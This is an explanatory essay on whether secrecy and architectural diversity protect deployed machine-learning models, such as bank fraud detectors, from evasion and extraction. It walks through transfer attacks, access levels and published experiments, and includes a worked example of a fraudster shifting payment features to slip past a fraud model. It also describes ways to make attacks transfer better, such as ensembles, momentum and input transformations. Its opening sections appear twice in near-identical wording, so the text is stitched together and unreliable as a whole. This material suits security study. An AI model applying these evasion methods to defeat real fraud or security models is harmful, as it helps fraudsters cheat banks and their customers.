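# Do secret models and varied architectures protect deployed machine-learning systems from attack?

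## What does keeping a model secret hide, and from whom?

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. To build a fraud detector, a bank collects past payments with known outcomes, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the model to match those outcomes as closely as possible. The bank then runs the model on new payments. Lenders build credit scores and trading firms build price forecasts in much the same way. Each of these models has opponents who gain when it errs. A fraudster wants a stolen card to pass, and an applicant wants a loan that the lender would otherwise refuse. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) gives the example of an adversary who manipulates the inputs of a high-frequency trading model so that it issues disadvantageous orders. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and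 the defences against them.

Some firms rely on attackers not knowing how their systems work, an approach security engineers call security by obscurity. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups. One, in cybersecurity, could not yet imagine how an attacker would fool the model in real life, "since we are pretty close on our development" (presumably "closed"). Another, in healthcare, thought that an attacker would have "to exactly know how we deploy". A third had already seen common criminals, who had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning, commit semi-automated fraud through gaps in AI systems.

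In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked 12 professionals how to secure models. One wanted the parameters protected, and another wanted layers of different models to avoid a single point of failure. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, but they suggest two claims about what protects a deployed model. The first is that secrecy does, and the second is that architectural diversity does, meaning the use of models of different design within one system or across firms. Neither claim can be tested until someone specifies what is secret, from whom, and against which attack.

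### Six secrets and several audiences

A firm with a "secret model" may be hiding any of six things. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers learned in training. The architecture is the form of the function that uses them, such as a weighted sum, a collection of decision trees, or a neural network with a certain arrangement of layers. The firm may also hide the training data, the input features (such as amount, time of day and merchant), and the decision threshold, which is the score above which the bank blocks a payment. The sixth, which is easy to overlook, is whether the model has any defence against manipulated inputs.

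Several of these are partly public from the start. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, and 48.1% took models from third parties and trained them further. If the starting model is public, an outsider who guesses which one was used has the architecture and a first approximation to the weights. Although 71.6% kept their training data closed to outsiders, about one in six of that group drew more than half of it from public sources. A loan applicant can read many of the input features of the lender's model off the application form.

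Even keeping secret whether a model has a defence can sometimes hinder an attacker. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) studies attackers who develop their manipulations on a surrogate model, a stand-in that they own, and then use them on the target model, the one that the firm has deployed. It reports that, across nine attacks and 181 models, attackers were more successful when the surrogate and target either both had a defence or both lacked one.

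A model that is secret from customers may not be secret from staff or suppliers. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies of language models offered as cloud services. They distinguish six classes of adversary, including the ordinary user who can only send queries and the provider or intermediary that runs the service and sees its whole configuration. They also describe private deployments, common in finance, in which the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits, so a vendor's secret model may be on the customer's machines. Papernot adds that an insider could leak the model, or someone who owns a device that contains it could reverse-engineer the software.

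### Evasion and extraction

The two attacks that matter most here are evasion, which changes an input so that a deployed model gives a wrong output, and model extraction, which uses the model's answers to recover its parameters or build a working imitation of it. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists them as separate attacks. They also do different harm, since evasion corrupts a decision and extraction takes something confidential. In practice, extraction often prepares for evasion, because an attacker with a good copy of the model can test altered inputs on it first.

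The usual tool of evasion is the adversarial example, an input changed slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. Finding one is an optimisation problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, x the original input and y the right answer. The loss L grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer. The attacker picks the change δ to the input that makes the loss as large as possible while keeping the size of the change, ‖δ‖, within a bound ε. For a photograph, the bound keeps the change hard to see. For a payment, it can represent how much the fraudster can alter and still profit.

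A model with two features shows the mechanics. Suppose that a bank computes the score

s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1

and blocks a payment when s is above zero. Let x₁ be the amount and x₂ the number of earlier payments to the same recipient, both rescaled to comparable units. A fraudulent payment with x₁ = 1.2 and x₂ = 1.1 scores 0.3, and the bank blocks it. Now let the fraudster change each feature by at most 0.15. Since the right answer is "fraud", the loss grows as the score falls, so the best move is to lower the amount to 1.05 and raise the payment history to 1.25 with a few small transfers beforehand. The new score is −0.15 and the payment goes through. In general the fraudster can lower this score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 3ε, so a bound of 0.1 is already enough.

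Secrecy would have hidden the exact weights, 2 and −1, but the fraudster needed only their signs to choose the direction of the change, and anyone might guess that large sums look suspicious and familiar recipients do not. A surrogate with weights 5 and −3 would lead to the same choice. The attacker needs the exact values to work out how far to go and whether that will suffice. A neural network with thousands of features is a harder case, because the helpful direction for each feature can vary from one input to the next and is rarely obvious from common sense. The attacker then depends on transfer, the tendency of an attack on one model to work on another.

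### Levels of access

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks partly by what the attacker knows and can do. A common division is between white-box access, where the attacker fully knows the model's architecture and parameters, and black-box access, where the attacker can send inputs and see outputs but not the model's internals. In a NIST presentation, Vassilev adds a gray-box category between them for partial knowledge. For questions about secrecy, it helps to divide black-box access further by what the model returns.

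| Access | What the attacker has | How the attacker looks for a harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture and parameters | Calculates which way to move each feature |
| Black-box with scores | The model's numerical output for chosen inputs | Nudges features and watches the score move |
| Black-box with decisions only | "Blocked" or "allowed" for chosen inputs | Searches for the points where the decision flips |
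| No queries | Similar data, published methods, guesses | Attacks a surrogate and hopes that the result transfers |

An attack of the last kind is called a transfer attack, and one that the attacker builds from the target's own outputs is called a query attack. Exact scores can reveal much more to an attacker than decisions alone. In the two-feature example, the scores for three well-chosen inputs give three equations, which the attacker can solve for the bank's three secret numbers. If the same attacker sees only "blocked" or "allowed", they have to locate the boundary by trying one input after another.

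Grosse and colleagues asked which of these positions outsiders hold in practice. Of their respondents, 75.5% gave outsiders no access to the model, but only 37% withheld its outputs. The most common combination, at 32.8%, let outsiders send queries and see the outputs but kept the model and its training data closed. Another 25.1% gave no access to anything. The conditions for white-box evasion held for 4.1% of respondents, and those for black-box evasion for 34.6%.

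Query limits tended towards extremes. About 16% of respondents allowed outsiders fewer than 100 queries, and about as many set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that most of the published black-box evasion attacks in the paper's comparison needed. Academic attacks therefore often rely on a number of queries that few real systems allow. Finance and insurance made up just 4.8% of the companies in the survey, so I would not apply these shares to banks.

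## What does keeping a model secret hide, and from whom?

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. To build a fraud detector, a bank takes past payments that it knows were fraudulent or legitimate, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. The bank then runs the model on new payments. Lenders build credit scores and trading firms build price forecasts in much the same way. Each of these models has opponents who gain when it makes a mistake. A fraudster wants a payment on a stolen card to be approved, and an applicant wants a loan that the lender would otherwise refuse. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) describes an adversary who manipulates the inputs of a high-frequency trading model so that it issues disadvantageous orders. Adversarial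 machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them.

Some firms rely on attackers not knowing how their systems work, which security engineers call security by obscurity. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups. One, who worked in cybersecurity, could not yet imagine how an attacker would fool the model in real life, "since we are pretty close on our development" (presumably "closed"). Another, in healthcare, thought that an attacker would have "to exactly know how we deploy". But a third had already seen common criminals, who had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning, exploit gaps in AI systems to commit semi-automated fraud.

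When Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, asked 12 professionals how to secure models, one wanted to protect the parameters and another wanted layers of different models, to avoid a single point of failure. Samples this small cannot show how common such views are. The two answers do suggest two claims, that secrecy protects a deployed model and that architectural diversity does, meaning the use of models of different design within one system or across firms. Neither claim can be tested until someone specifies what is secret, from whom, and against which attack.

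### Six secrets and several audiences

A firm with a "secret model" may be hiding any of six things. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers fitted during training. The architecture is the form of the function that uses them, such as a weighted sum, a collection of decision trees, or a neural network with a particular arrangement of layers. The third and fourth are the training data and the input features, such as a payment's amount, time of day and merchant. The fifth is the decision threshold, the score above which the bank blocks a payment. The sixth, which is easy to overlook, is whether the model has any defence against manipulated inputs.

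Several parts of a secret system are partly public from the start. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that 48.1% took models from third parties and trained them further. If the starting model is public, an outsider who guesses which one was used has the architecture and a first approximation of the weights. In the same survey, 71.6% kept their training data closed to outsiders, but about one in six of that group drew more than half of it from public sources. Input features can also be public. A loan applicant, for example, can read many of them off the application form.

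It can be worth hiding even whether a model has a defence, because knowing this can sometimes help attackers. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) examines attackers who develop their manipulations on a surrogate model that they own, then use them on the target model that a firm has deployed. Either model may have a defence or lack one. Across nine attacks and 181 models, attackers succeeded more often when the surrogate and target both had a defence or both lacked one.

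A model hidden from customers may still be visible to staff or suppliers. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies of language models offered as cloud services. Their six classes of adversary include the ordinary user who can only send queries and the provider or intermediary that runs the service and sees its whole configuration. They also describe private deployments, common in finance, in which the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits, so the vendor's secret model may sit on the customer's machines. Papernot adds that an insider could leak the model, or the owner of a device that contains it could reverse-engineer the software.

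### Evasion and extraction

The two attacks that matter most here are evasion and model extraction. In evasion, an attacker changes the input to make a deployed model give a wrong output. In model extraction, an attacker uses the model's answers to recover its parameters or build a working imitation of it. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists them as separate attacks, and they do different harm, since evasion corrupts a decision and extraction takes something confidential. But extraction can also help with evasion, because an attacker who has a good copy of the model can test altered inputs on it first.

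The usual tool of evasion is the adversarial example, an input changed slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. Finding one is an optimisation problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, x the original input and y the right answer. The loss L grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer. The attacker picks the change δ that makes the loss largest while keeping the size of the change, ‖δ‖, within a bound ε. For a photograph, the bound keeps the change hard to see, while for a payment it can stand for how much the fraudster can alter and still profit.

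A model with two features shows the mechanics. Suppose that a bank computes the score

s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1

and blocks a payment when s is above zero. Let x₁ be the amount and x₂ the number of earlier payments to the same recipient, both rescaled to comparable units. A fraudulent payment with x₁ = 1.2 and x₂ = 1.1 scores 0.3, and the bank blocks it. Now let the fraudster change each feature by at most 0.15. Since the right answer is "fraud", the loss grows as the score falls, so the best move is to lower the amount to 1.05 and raise the payment history to 1.25 with a few small transfers beforehand. The new score is −0.15 and the payment goes through. In general the fraudster can lower this score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 3ε, so a bound of 0.1 is already enough.

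Keeping the weights secret would have done little to stop the fraudster. Choosing the direction of the change required only the signs of the weights 2 and −1, and anyone might guess that large sums look suspicious and familiar recipients do not. A surrogate with weights of 5 and −3 gives the same direction. The attacker can use the exact values to work out how large a change to make and whether it will be enough. Attacking a neural network with thousands of features is harder, because the helpful direction for each feature can vary from one input to the next and is rarely possible to guess by common sense. An attacker without access to such a network depends on transfer, the tendency of an attack on one model to work on another.

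### Levels of access

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks partly by what the attacker knows and can do. An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters. An attacker with black-box access can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see inside the model. Vassilev, in a NIST presentation, adds a gray-box category for partial knowledge. For questions about secrecy, it helps to divide black-box access further by what the system returns.

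| Access | What the attacker has | How the attacker looks for a harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture and parameters | Calculates which way to move each feature |
| Black-box with scores | The model's numerical output for chosen inputs | Nudges features and watches the score move |
| Black-box with decisions only | "Blocked" or "allowed" for chosen inputs | Searches for the points where the decision flips |
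| No queries | Similar data, published methods, guesses | Attacks a surrogate and hopes that the result transfers |

A transfer attack starts from a surrogate, and a query attack is built from the target's own answers. Query attacks can be much easier when the target returns scores instead of only decisions. In the two-feature example, exact scores for three well-chosen inputs give the attacker three equations, which are enough to solve for the three unknown numbers in the bank's model. If the bank returns only "blocked" or "allowed", the same attacker has to locate the boundary by trying one input after another.

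Grosse and colleagues asked respondents which of these positions outsiders actually occupy. Of the respondents, 75.5% gave outsiders no access to the model itself, but only 37% withheld its outputs. The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders send queries and see the results but not access the model or its training data. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access to anything. The conditions for white-box evasion held for 4.1% of respondents, and those for black-box evasion held for 34.6%.

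Query limits tended towards extremes. About 16% of respondents allowed outsiders fewer than 100 queries, and about as many set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that many published black-box evasion attacks need. Finance and insurance made up just 4.8% of the companies surveyed, so the shares may look different for banks. A bank's fraud model is also hard to place in the survey's categories. It may have no public interface, yet outsiders can learn its decisions by seeing whether a payment clears, though each such query uses up a card or an account.

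### Can the weights be the key?

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and may fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key, the short secret that sender and receiver share, has to stay hidden. The third is that the correspondents can change the key at will. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, Gantmann and Akhawe think people often forget this requirement. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, takes the two together to mean that any security system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace, because every secret is a potential source of breakage.

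In 1949 Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, restated the principle as an assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". He called the assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to find the system out eventually. To anyone who found it too strong, he replied that if the enemy does not know which of three types of cipher a sender uses, the choice of type can be treated as part of the key. Shannon measured a key by the logarithm of the number of equally likely possibilities. By the same measure, a firm that hides which of eight equally likely model families it uses has hidden log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whereas modern cipher keys commonly have 128 bits or more. An attacker can try all eight families in turn, and need not do that if one attack works on most of them.

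The weights seem a better candidate for a secret because a neural network may have millions of them, far too many to guess. But they influence every answer the system gives, so each answer is a clue to them. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) likens working out the weights from these answers to a chosen-plaintext attack, in which a codebreaker picks messages, sees them in encrypted form and tries to work out the key. Cipher designers build ciphers to resist such attacks, but model builders aim primarily for accuracy. An accurate model cannot give answers that look random, the way encrypted messages should.

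Stolen weights are also harder to replace than a stolen cipher key. A bank can change a key in moments, but if its weights are stolen, it has to train and validate another model, and until then the stolen copy still describes the model in service. The new model may also be too similar to the old one to help. Shannon observed that a cipher's secrecy depends on the other keys the sender might have chosen. Weights aren't chosen as freely, because training drives them towards whatever predicts the data, and an outsider with similar data, some of it public, can train a surrogate that behaves similarly. The individual weights may be quite different, but a fraudster only needs to know what the model will let through.

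Weights make a poor key, but a designer can try to add a separate one. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed a classifier with a separate secret block. They assumed an attacker who knows the architecture, has the training data and sees the output for every input. Whether or not the defence works, its design follows Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even when everything except the key is known.

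### Preventing an attack and raising its cost

In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede that the intuition behind secrecy is technically correct, because an attacker who does not know how a system works has to find out first. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, which they call risky at best and a source of false security at worst.

The disagreement is easier to handle if we separate two meanings of "protect". In the first, a defence prevents evasion of a given size if the model's answer stays right for every change δ within the bound ε. This is a property of the function f, which secrecy does not change. In the two-feature example, the fraudulent payment is within 0.1 of being accepted whether the weights are secret or public.

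What secrecy can do is raise the attacker's cost. Papernot describes real-world security in general this way, as a matter of raising the threshold for a successful attack, and Grosse and colleagues likewise assume that attackers go ahead only when the benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose that a successful fraud brings in G, that it succeeds with probability p, that each attempt costs c, and that finding out how the model behaves costs a one-off sum F. Over n attempts the scheme pays if

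pG > c + F/n

Secrecy mainly raises F. An F of $50,000 adds $5,000 to the cost of each attempt for someone who plans ten frauds, but only $5 for a ring that plans ten thousand. Secrecy may therefore stop an occasional cheat but have little effect on an organised ring. The firm can make the attacker pay F again by changing the model, provided the new model behaves differently.

Diversity could help in either sense. A system that combines several models computes a different function from any one of them, and may resist input changes that would fool a single model. Across firms, different designs might force an attacker to incur F separately for each target. Papernot lists combining different learners as a way to improve security, although his example concerns privacy. He also notes that mixing operating system versions in a computer network generally weakens security. Both possible benefits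 depend on how far models of different designs make different mistakes.

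## Why does an attack built on one model often work on another?

Separately trained models share many of their mistakes, and some of the first clear evidence came from images of handwritten digits. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale digits, and searched for the smallest change that would make a neural network misread each one. They then gave the altered images to other networks. Some of the images also fooled networks with different layers, and a few fooled networks trained on entirely different images. So the harmful changes did not all depend on accidents of one network's training, such as its random starting weights.

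The researchers tested the effect of the data by splitting the 60,000 training images into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half, and a third network, with the same layer sizes as the first, on the second half. Images altered to fool the first network fooled the second 26.2% of the time and the third only 5.9% of the time. Random noise of about the same strength gave error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, close to the networks' error rates on clean images. The researchers then enlarged the changes from a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The altered images then fooled the second network 98% of the time and the third 43% of the time, while noise of that size still caused errors below 3%.

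Changing the training images reduced the transfer of attacks between models more than changing the layer sizes did, so keeping its data secret may protect a firm more than keeping its architecture secret. This is weak evidence, because the networks were tiny and the two sets of training images were halves of the same collection.

Such figures are evidence of transfer only if the model makes fewer errors on clean images. In another of the paper's experiments, a heavily simplified linear model misclassified 21.1% of the images altered to fool a neural network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images.

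### Beyond neural networks

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how attacks can transfer between two neural networks, between different learning techniques, and even between models that do different tasks. Most early work involved at least one neural network. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow widened the test to five techniques, again on MNIST: neural networks; logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability; support vector machines, which fit the boundary with the widest gap between classes; decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the features; and nearest neighbours, which labels an input by the most similar training examples.

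They first tested transfer within each technique by training five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 images. Attacks transferred between logistic regression models at rates above 94% and between neural networks at rates of at least 49%. The other three techniques were somewhat more resistant. To test transfer across techniques, they trained one model of each kind on the full training set and added a sixth target that took a majority vote of the five.

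| Surrogate | Target | Altered images that the target misread |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Support vector machine | 91.43% |
| Logistic regression | Decision tree | 87.42% |
| Logistic regression | Majority vote of all five | 44.14% |
| Each technique in turn | Decision tree | 47.20% to 89.29% |
| Each technique in turn | Neural network | 0.82% to 38.27% |

These results are mainly of historical interest because they come from undefended digit classifiers and the attacks were not equally strong. The attack on decision trees changed inputs by an average of about 1% by the paper's measure, compared with 11.5% for the other techniques, so some of the low rates may reflect a weak attack more than a resistant target. The experiment still showed that an attacker can fool a model without using the same learning technique.

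It also showed that attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other, and a later experiment confirmed this. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) trained 50 small neural networks and 50 support vector machines on random samples of MNIST. Attacks built on the networks fooled the support vector machines much more often than random changes did, but attacks built on the support vector machines fooled the networks only slightly more often than random changes did.

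### How much of an attack survives the move

A little calculus explains much of this pattern. Close to a given input x, a smooth loss function behaves almost like a straight slope. Its gradient lists the slope for each feature, and together these slopes point in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Let gₜ be the target's gradient and gₛ the surrogate's. For a small change δ, the target's loss rises by about

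Lₜ(x + δ) − Lₜ(x) ≈ δ · gₜ

where the dot means multiplying the two lists feature by feature and adding up the results. An attacker who cannot see gₜ takes a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient, so that δ = ε gₛ/‖gₛ‖. Putting this into the first formula gives

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε (gₛ · gₜ)/‖gₛ‖ = ε ‖gₜ‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With white-box access, the attacker would step along gₜ itself. The cosine would be 1 and the rise would be ε‖gₜ‖. The transferred attack therefore keeps a fraction cos θ of the white-box effect, or, put the other way, needs a change 1/cos θ times as large to do the same damage.

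Suppose a target model scores inputs by a weighted sum of two features, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and an attacker has to raise the score by 0.5 to cross the threshold. The gradient of the score is the weight vector (0.6, 0.8), which has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. An attacker with white-box access moves along this gradient, where each unit of change adds one to the score, so a change of length 0.5 is enough. An attacker who has only a surrogate that ignores the second feature moves along the surrogate's gradient, which points along (1, 0). The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 0.6, so each unit of change adds only 0.6 to the score, and the attacker needs a change of length 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

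The surrogate lacks the target's more important feature, yet the attack needs to be only two-thirds larger. Szegedy and colleagues happened to enlarge their changes by the same proportion. Their original changes were just large enough to fool the first network, and the formula may explain why so many failed on the others until they were enlarged.

A random direction does much worse when there are many features. The squared cosines between the target's gradient and a full set of perpendicular directions add up to 1, so in n dimensions a typical direction has a cosine of about 1/√n in magnitude. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, that is about 0.036. A typical random change would need a length of about 14 to cover a margin of 0.5, and half of all random changes would push the score the wrong way. A surrogate with a cosine of only 0.2 needs a length of 2.5, so by this measure a surrogate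 can resemble the target poorly and still be far better than guessing.

The calculation changes slightly for an attacker like the fraudster in the payment example, who can alter each feature by at most ε and needs to know only the sign of each weight. If p is the share of the target's total absolute weight on features where the surrogate's weight has the same sign as the target's, the attack keeps 2p − 1 of its white-box effect. For example, if the signs match on 80% of the weight, the attack keeps 60% of the effect.

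Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) developed this first-order account in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* and identified three factors. The first is the size of the target's input gradients, ‖gₜ‖, which determines how much any step can raise the target's loss. The second is gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients. The third, which the one-step formula leaves out, is the variability of the surrogate's loss, meaning how much the loss at a given input would change if the attacker retrained the surrogate on a different sample of data. When that variability is high, an attack may exploit quirks of the surrogate that retraining would remove and that the target doesn't share.

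They tested this explanation on handwritten digits and Android malware, among other data. Targets with large input gradients tended to be more vulnerable, and simpler surrogates tended to produce attacks that transferred better. Papernot and colleagues similarly found that attacks built on logistic regression transferred better than those built on a neural network, except when the target was itself a neural network. An attacker who cannot copy a complex target may therefore do well with a simple surrogate.

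Of the three factors, secrecy can affect only what the attacker knows about alignment. The target's gradients are the same size whether or not the model is secret, and the attacker chooses the surrogate. Gradient size also has to be judged relative to the margin, since doubling both a linear model's weights and its margin doesn't alter how much the attacker must change the input.

The formula's estimate gets worse as the step gets longer, because a neural network's output curves. A decision tree's output stays flat and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attacks from a smooth surrogate can still fool a tree if they carry the input across enough of its thresholds, as the 87.42% in the table shows.

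### Where the alignment comes from

An early explanation was that neural networks are more linear than they look. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) observes that different models often assign an adversarial example to the same wrong class. It proposes that networks trained by the usual methods all resemble the linear classifier that would fit the same data, so their effective weights are similar. To test this, the researchers built attacks on a deep network and gave them to two shallow models, one linear and one much less so. Linear behaviour accounted for a significant share of the mistakes the models shared, but not all of them. The similarity in weights is easiest to see in linear models. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows that two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s have weights that look alike.

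Researchers have also studied how many directions are harmful. Suppose an attacker can make a change k times as long as the white-box minimum. By the first-order formula, a change of that length succeeds in any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least 1/k, and up to k² such directions can be at right angles to one another. If k is 3, there can be up to nine. The more such directions each model has, the more likely two models are to share some.

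Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, constructed sets of perpendicular attack directions on one model and checked which ones also fooled another. They estimated that adversarial examples span a space of about 25 dimensions and that different models share a significant part of it. They also measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries along various directions from a test image. The boundaries were typically closer to each other than to the image, so a change that went slightly past one tended to cross both.

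In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that models share weaknesses because they can learn the same fragile patterns from data. These patterns really do predict the right answer, but a small change to the input can reverse them. A model trained only for accuracy will use them alongside sturdier ones. Fraud data could easily contain such patterns. For example, if fraudsters happened to favour one email provider, any model trained on past payments might learn to treat its addresses as a sign of fraud. A fraudster could then defeat that part of every such model by opening an account with another provider.

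Their main experiment isolated the fragile patterns. They took training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and altered each slightly so that a standard network put it in a chosen wrong class. They then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the photographs simply looked mislabelled, such as a dog marked "cat". When the wrong classes were chosen at random, a new network trained only on these images still classified about 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly. In a harder version, every image of a given class got the same wrong label, so the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still classified about 44% correctly, compared with 10% by chance. The tiny changes must have carried real information about the classes, which a second network could learn without any contact with the first.

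The researchers then linked this to transfer. They trained several architectures on images altered using one network and recorded how well each did on ordinary test images. The architectures that learned more from the altered images were also more easily fooled by attacks built on that network. This is only a correlation across a handful of architectures, but it is what one would expect if shared fragile patterns cause transfer. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, notes that such patterns would also explain why transfer occurs whatever the classifier's architecture.

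I find the data-based explanation more useful for judging secrecy because it predicts when transfer should fail. Tramèr and colleagues had already built a case where it should, by altering the digits so that a linear model and a quadratic one could each classify them accurately from different patterns. Attacks on one model then largely failed on the other. If the explanation is right, an attacker needs data with the same fragile patterns as the target's data, and hiding the weights does not stop the attacker from getting such data.

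Researchers have not settled why attacks transfer between models. The 2021 review *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* judged that the fundamental reasons were still poorly understood and that models do not always share adversarial examples. The explanations also overlap, since similar data can give models similar weights, and models with similar weights will share directions in which changing an input causes errors.

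### How attackers strengthen transfer

A surrogate's gradient may come partly from patterns that other models share and partly from its own quirks. If so, an attacker can reduce the effect of the quirks by attacking several surrogates at once and averaging their gradients. Suppose every model's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 2, with all these parts at right angles to one another. The cosine between one surrogate's gradient and the target's is then 0.2. Averaging four surrogates leaves the shared part unchanged but halves the length of the private part, which raises the cosine to about 0.32. Adding more surrogates can't raise it above about 0.45, because the target's gradient has a private part that no surrogate shares.

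In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether attacks transfer among five large image classifiers. They left out each network in turn, built attacks on the other four together, and tested the attacks on the one left out. It classified only 0% to 6% of the altered images correctly, according to the results reprinted in Goodfellow's lecture. Accuracy was 0% to 2% for the three networks from the ResNet family, and 5% and 6% for the other two.

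Adding surrogates helps less when one already works well. In *Teach Me to Trick*, Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) attacked a single CIFAR-10 classifier and succeeded on 93% of images with one surrogate, 91% with another and 96% with both. They also trained one small network to imitate the two surrogates. Its attacks succeeded 95% of the time, and producing 10,000 of them took 33 seconds instead of 200. The experiment is small, with one target, but it suggests that an attacker need not keep running several surrogates to benefit from them.

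All of these attackers would accept any wrong answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that attacks designed to produce one particular wrong answer rarely produced the same answer on another model. This limitation does little to protect a bank whose fraud model has only two possible answers, since the only wrong answer for a fraudulent payment is the one the fraudster wants.

An attacker with only one surrogate can average over other things, such as the gradients from successive steps of the attack. Attacks usually take many small steps, recalculating the surrogate's gradient after each one, which fits the change to the input very closely to the surrogate, including its quirks. With momentum, the attacker follows a running total of the gradients, in which older ones gradually fade, instead of the latest gradient alone. Directions that persist from step to step build up in this total, while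 those that keep reversing cancel out.

Varied inputs work on the same idea. At each step, the attacker makes several versions of the altered image, for example by resizing or shifting it, and averages the surrogate's gradients over them. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, write the aim as

maximise (1/N) Σ L(fₛ(Tᵢ(x + δ)), y)

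where fₛ is the surrogate and T₁ to T_N are the N transformations. They call this an implicit ensemble, because running one model on N transformed inputs amounts to using N slightly different models. It can still inherit the surrogate's quirks, since all N versions share the same weights.

An attacker can also average over different inputs to look for one change, called a universal perturbation, that fools a model on many of them. Finding one takes no extra work for a linear model such as the two-feature fraud model, where the same change lowers every payment's score by the same amount. A neural network's gradient varies from input to input, so a universal perturbation can exist only if the gradients at different inputs have enough in common.

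*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) found that an attack built on one network often works on others. The paper's algorithm builds a single change to apply to every image. It goes through a set of images one at a time, and whenever the current change fails to fool the network, it adds the smallest extra change that would, then shrinks the total back within the allowed size. The finished change also works on images outside that set. A change computed for the VGG-19 network fooled each of the other tested architectures on more than 53% of images. An attacker can prepare such a change in advance, which matters when there is no time to calculate one for each input or when the attacker must act before seeing the input.

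### Which gains survive a fair comparison

Researchers have proposed well over a hundred ways to improve transfer, often comparing them with weak alternatives. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reran many of these methods under common settings. They used 1,000 images, allowed each pixel to change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and ran iterative attacks for ten steps. The surrogate was usually ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters.

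Their overall averages include results on the surrogate models, which favors attacks that use several surrogates. The table below instead averages their results over four vision transformers, networks of a different design that none of these attacks used as a surrogate.

| Attack | Surrogates | Average success on the four transformers |
|---|---|---|
| One large step | ResNet-50 | 16.0% |
| Ten plain steps | ResNet-50 | 12.3% |
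| Ten steps with momentum | ResNet-50 | 22.8% |
| Momentum and one resized input per step | ResNet-50 | 40.5% |
| Momentum and several resized inputs per step | ResNet-50 | 65.3% |
| Momentum and plain averaging over surrogates | Four convolutional networks | 54.4% |

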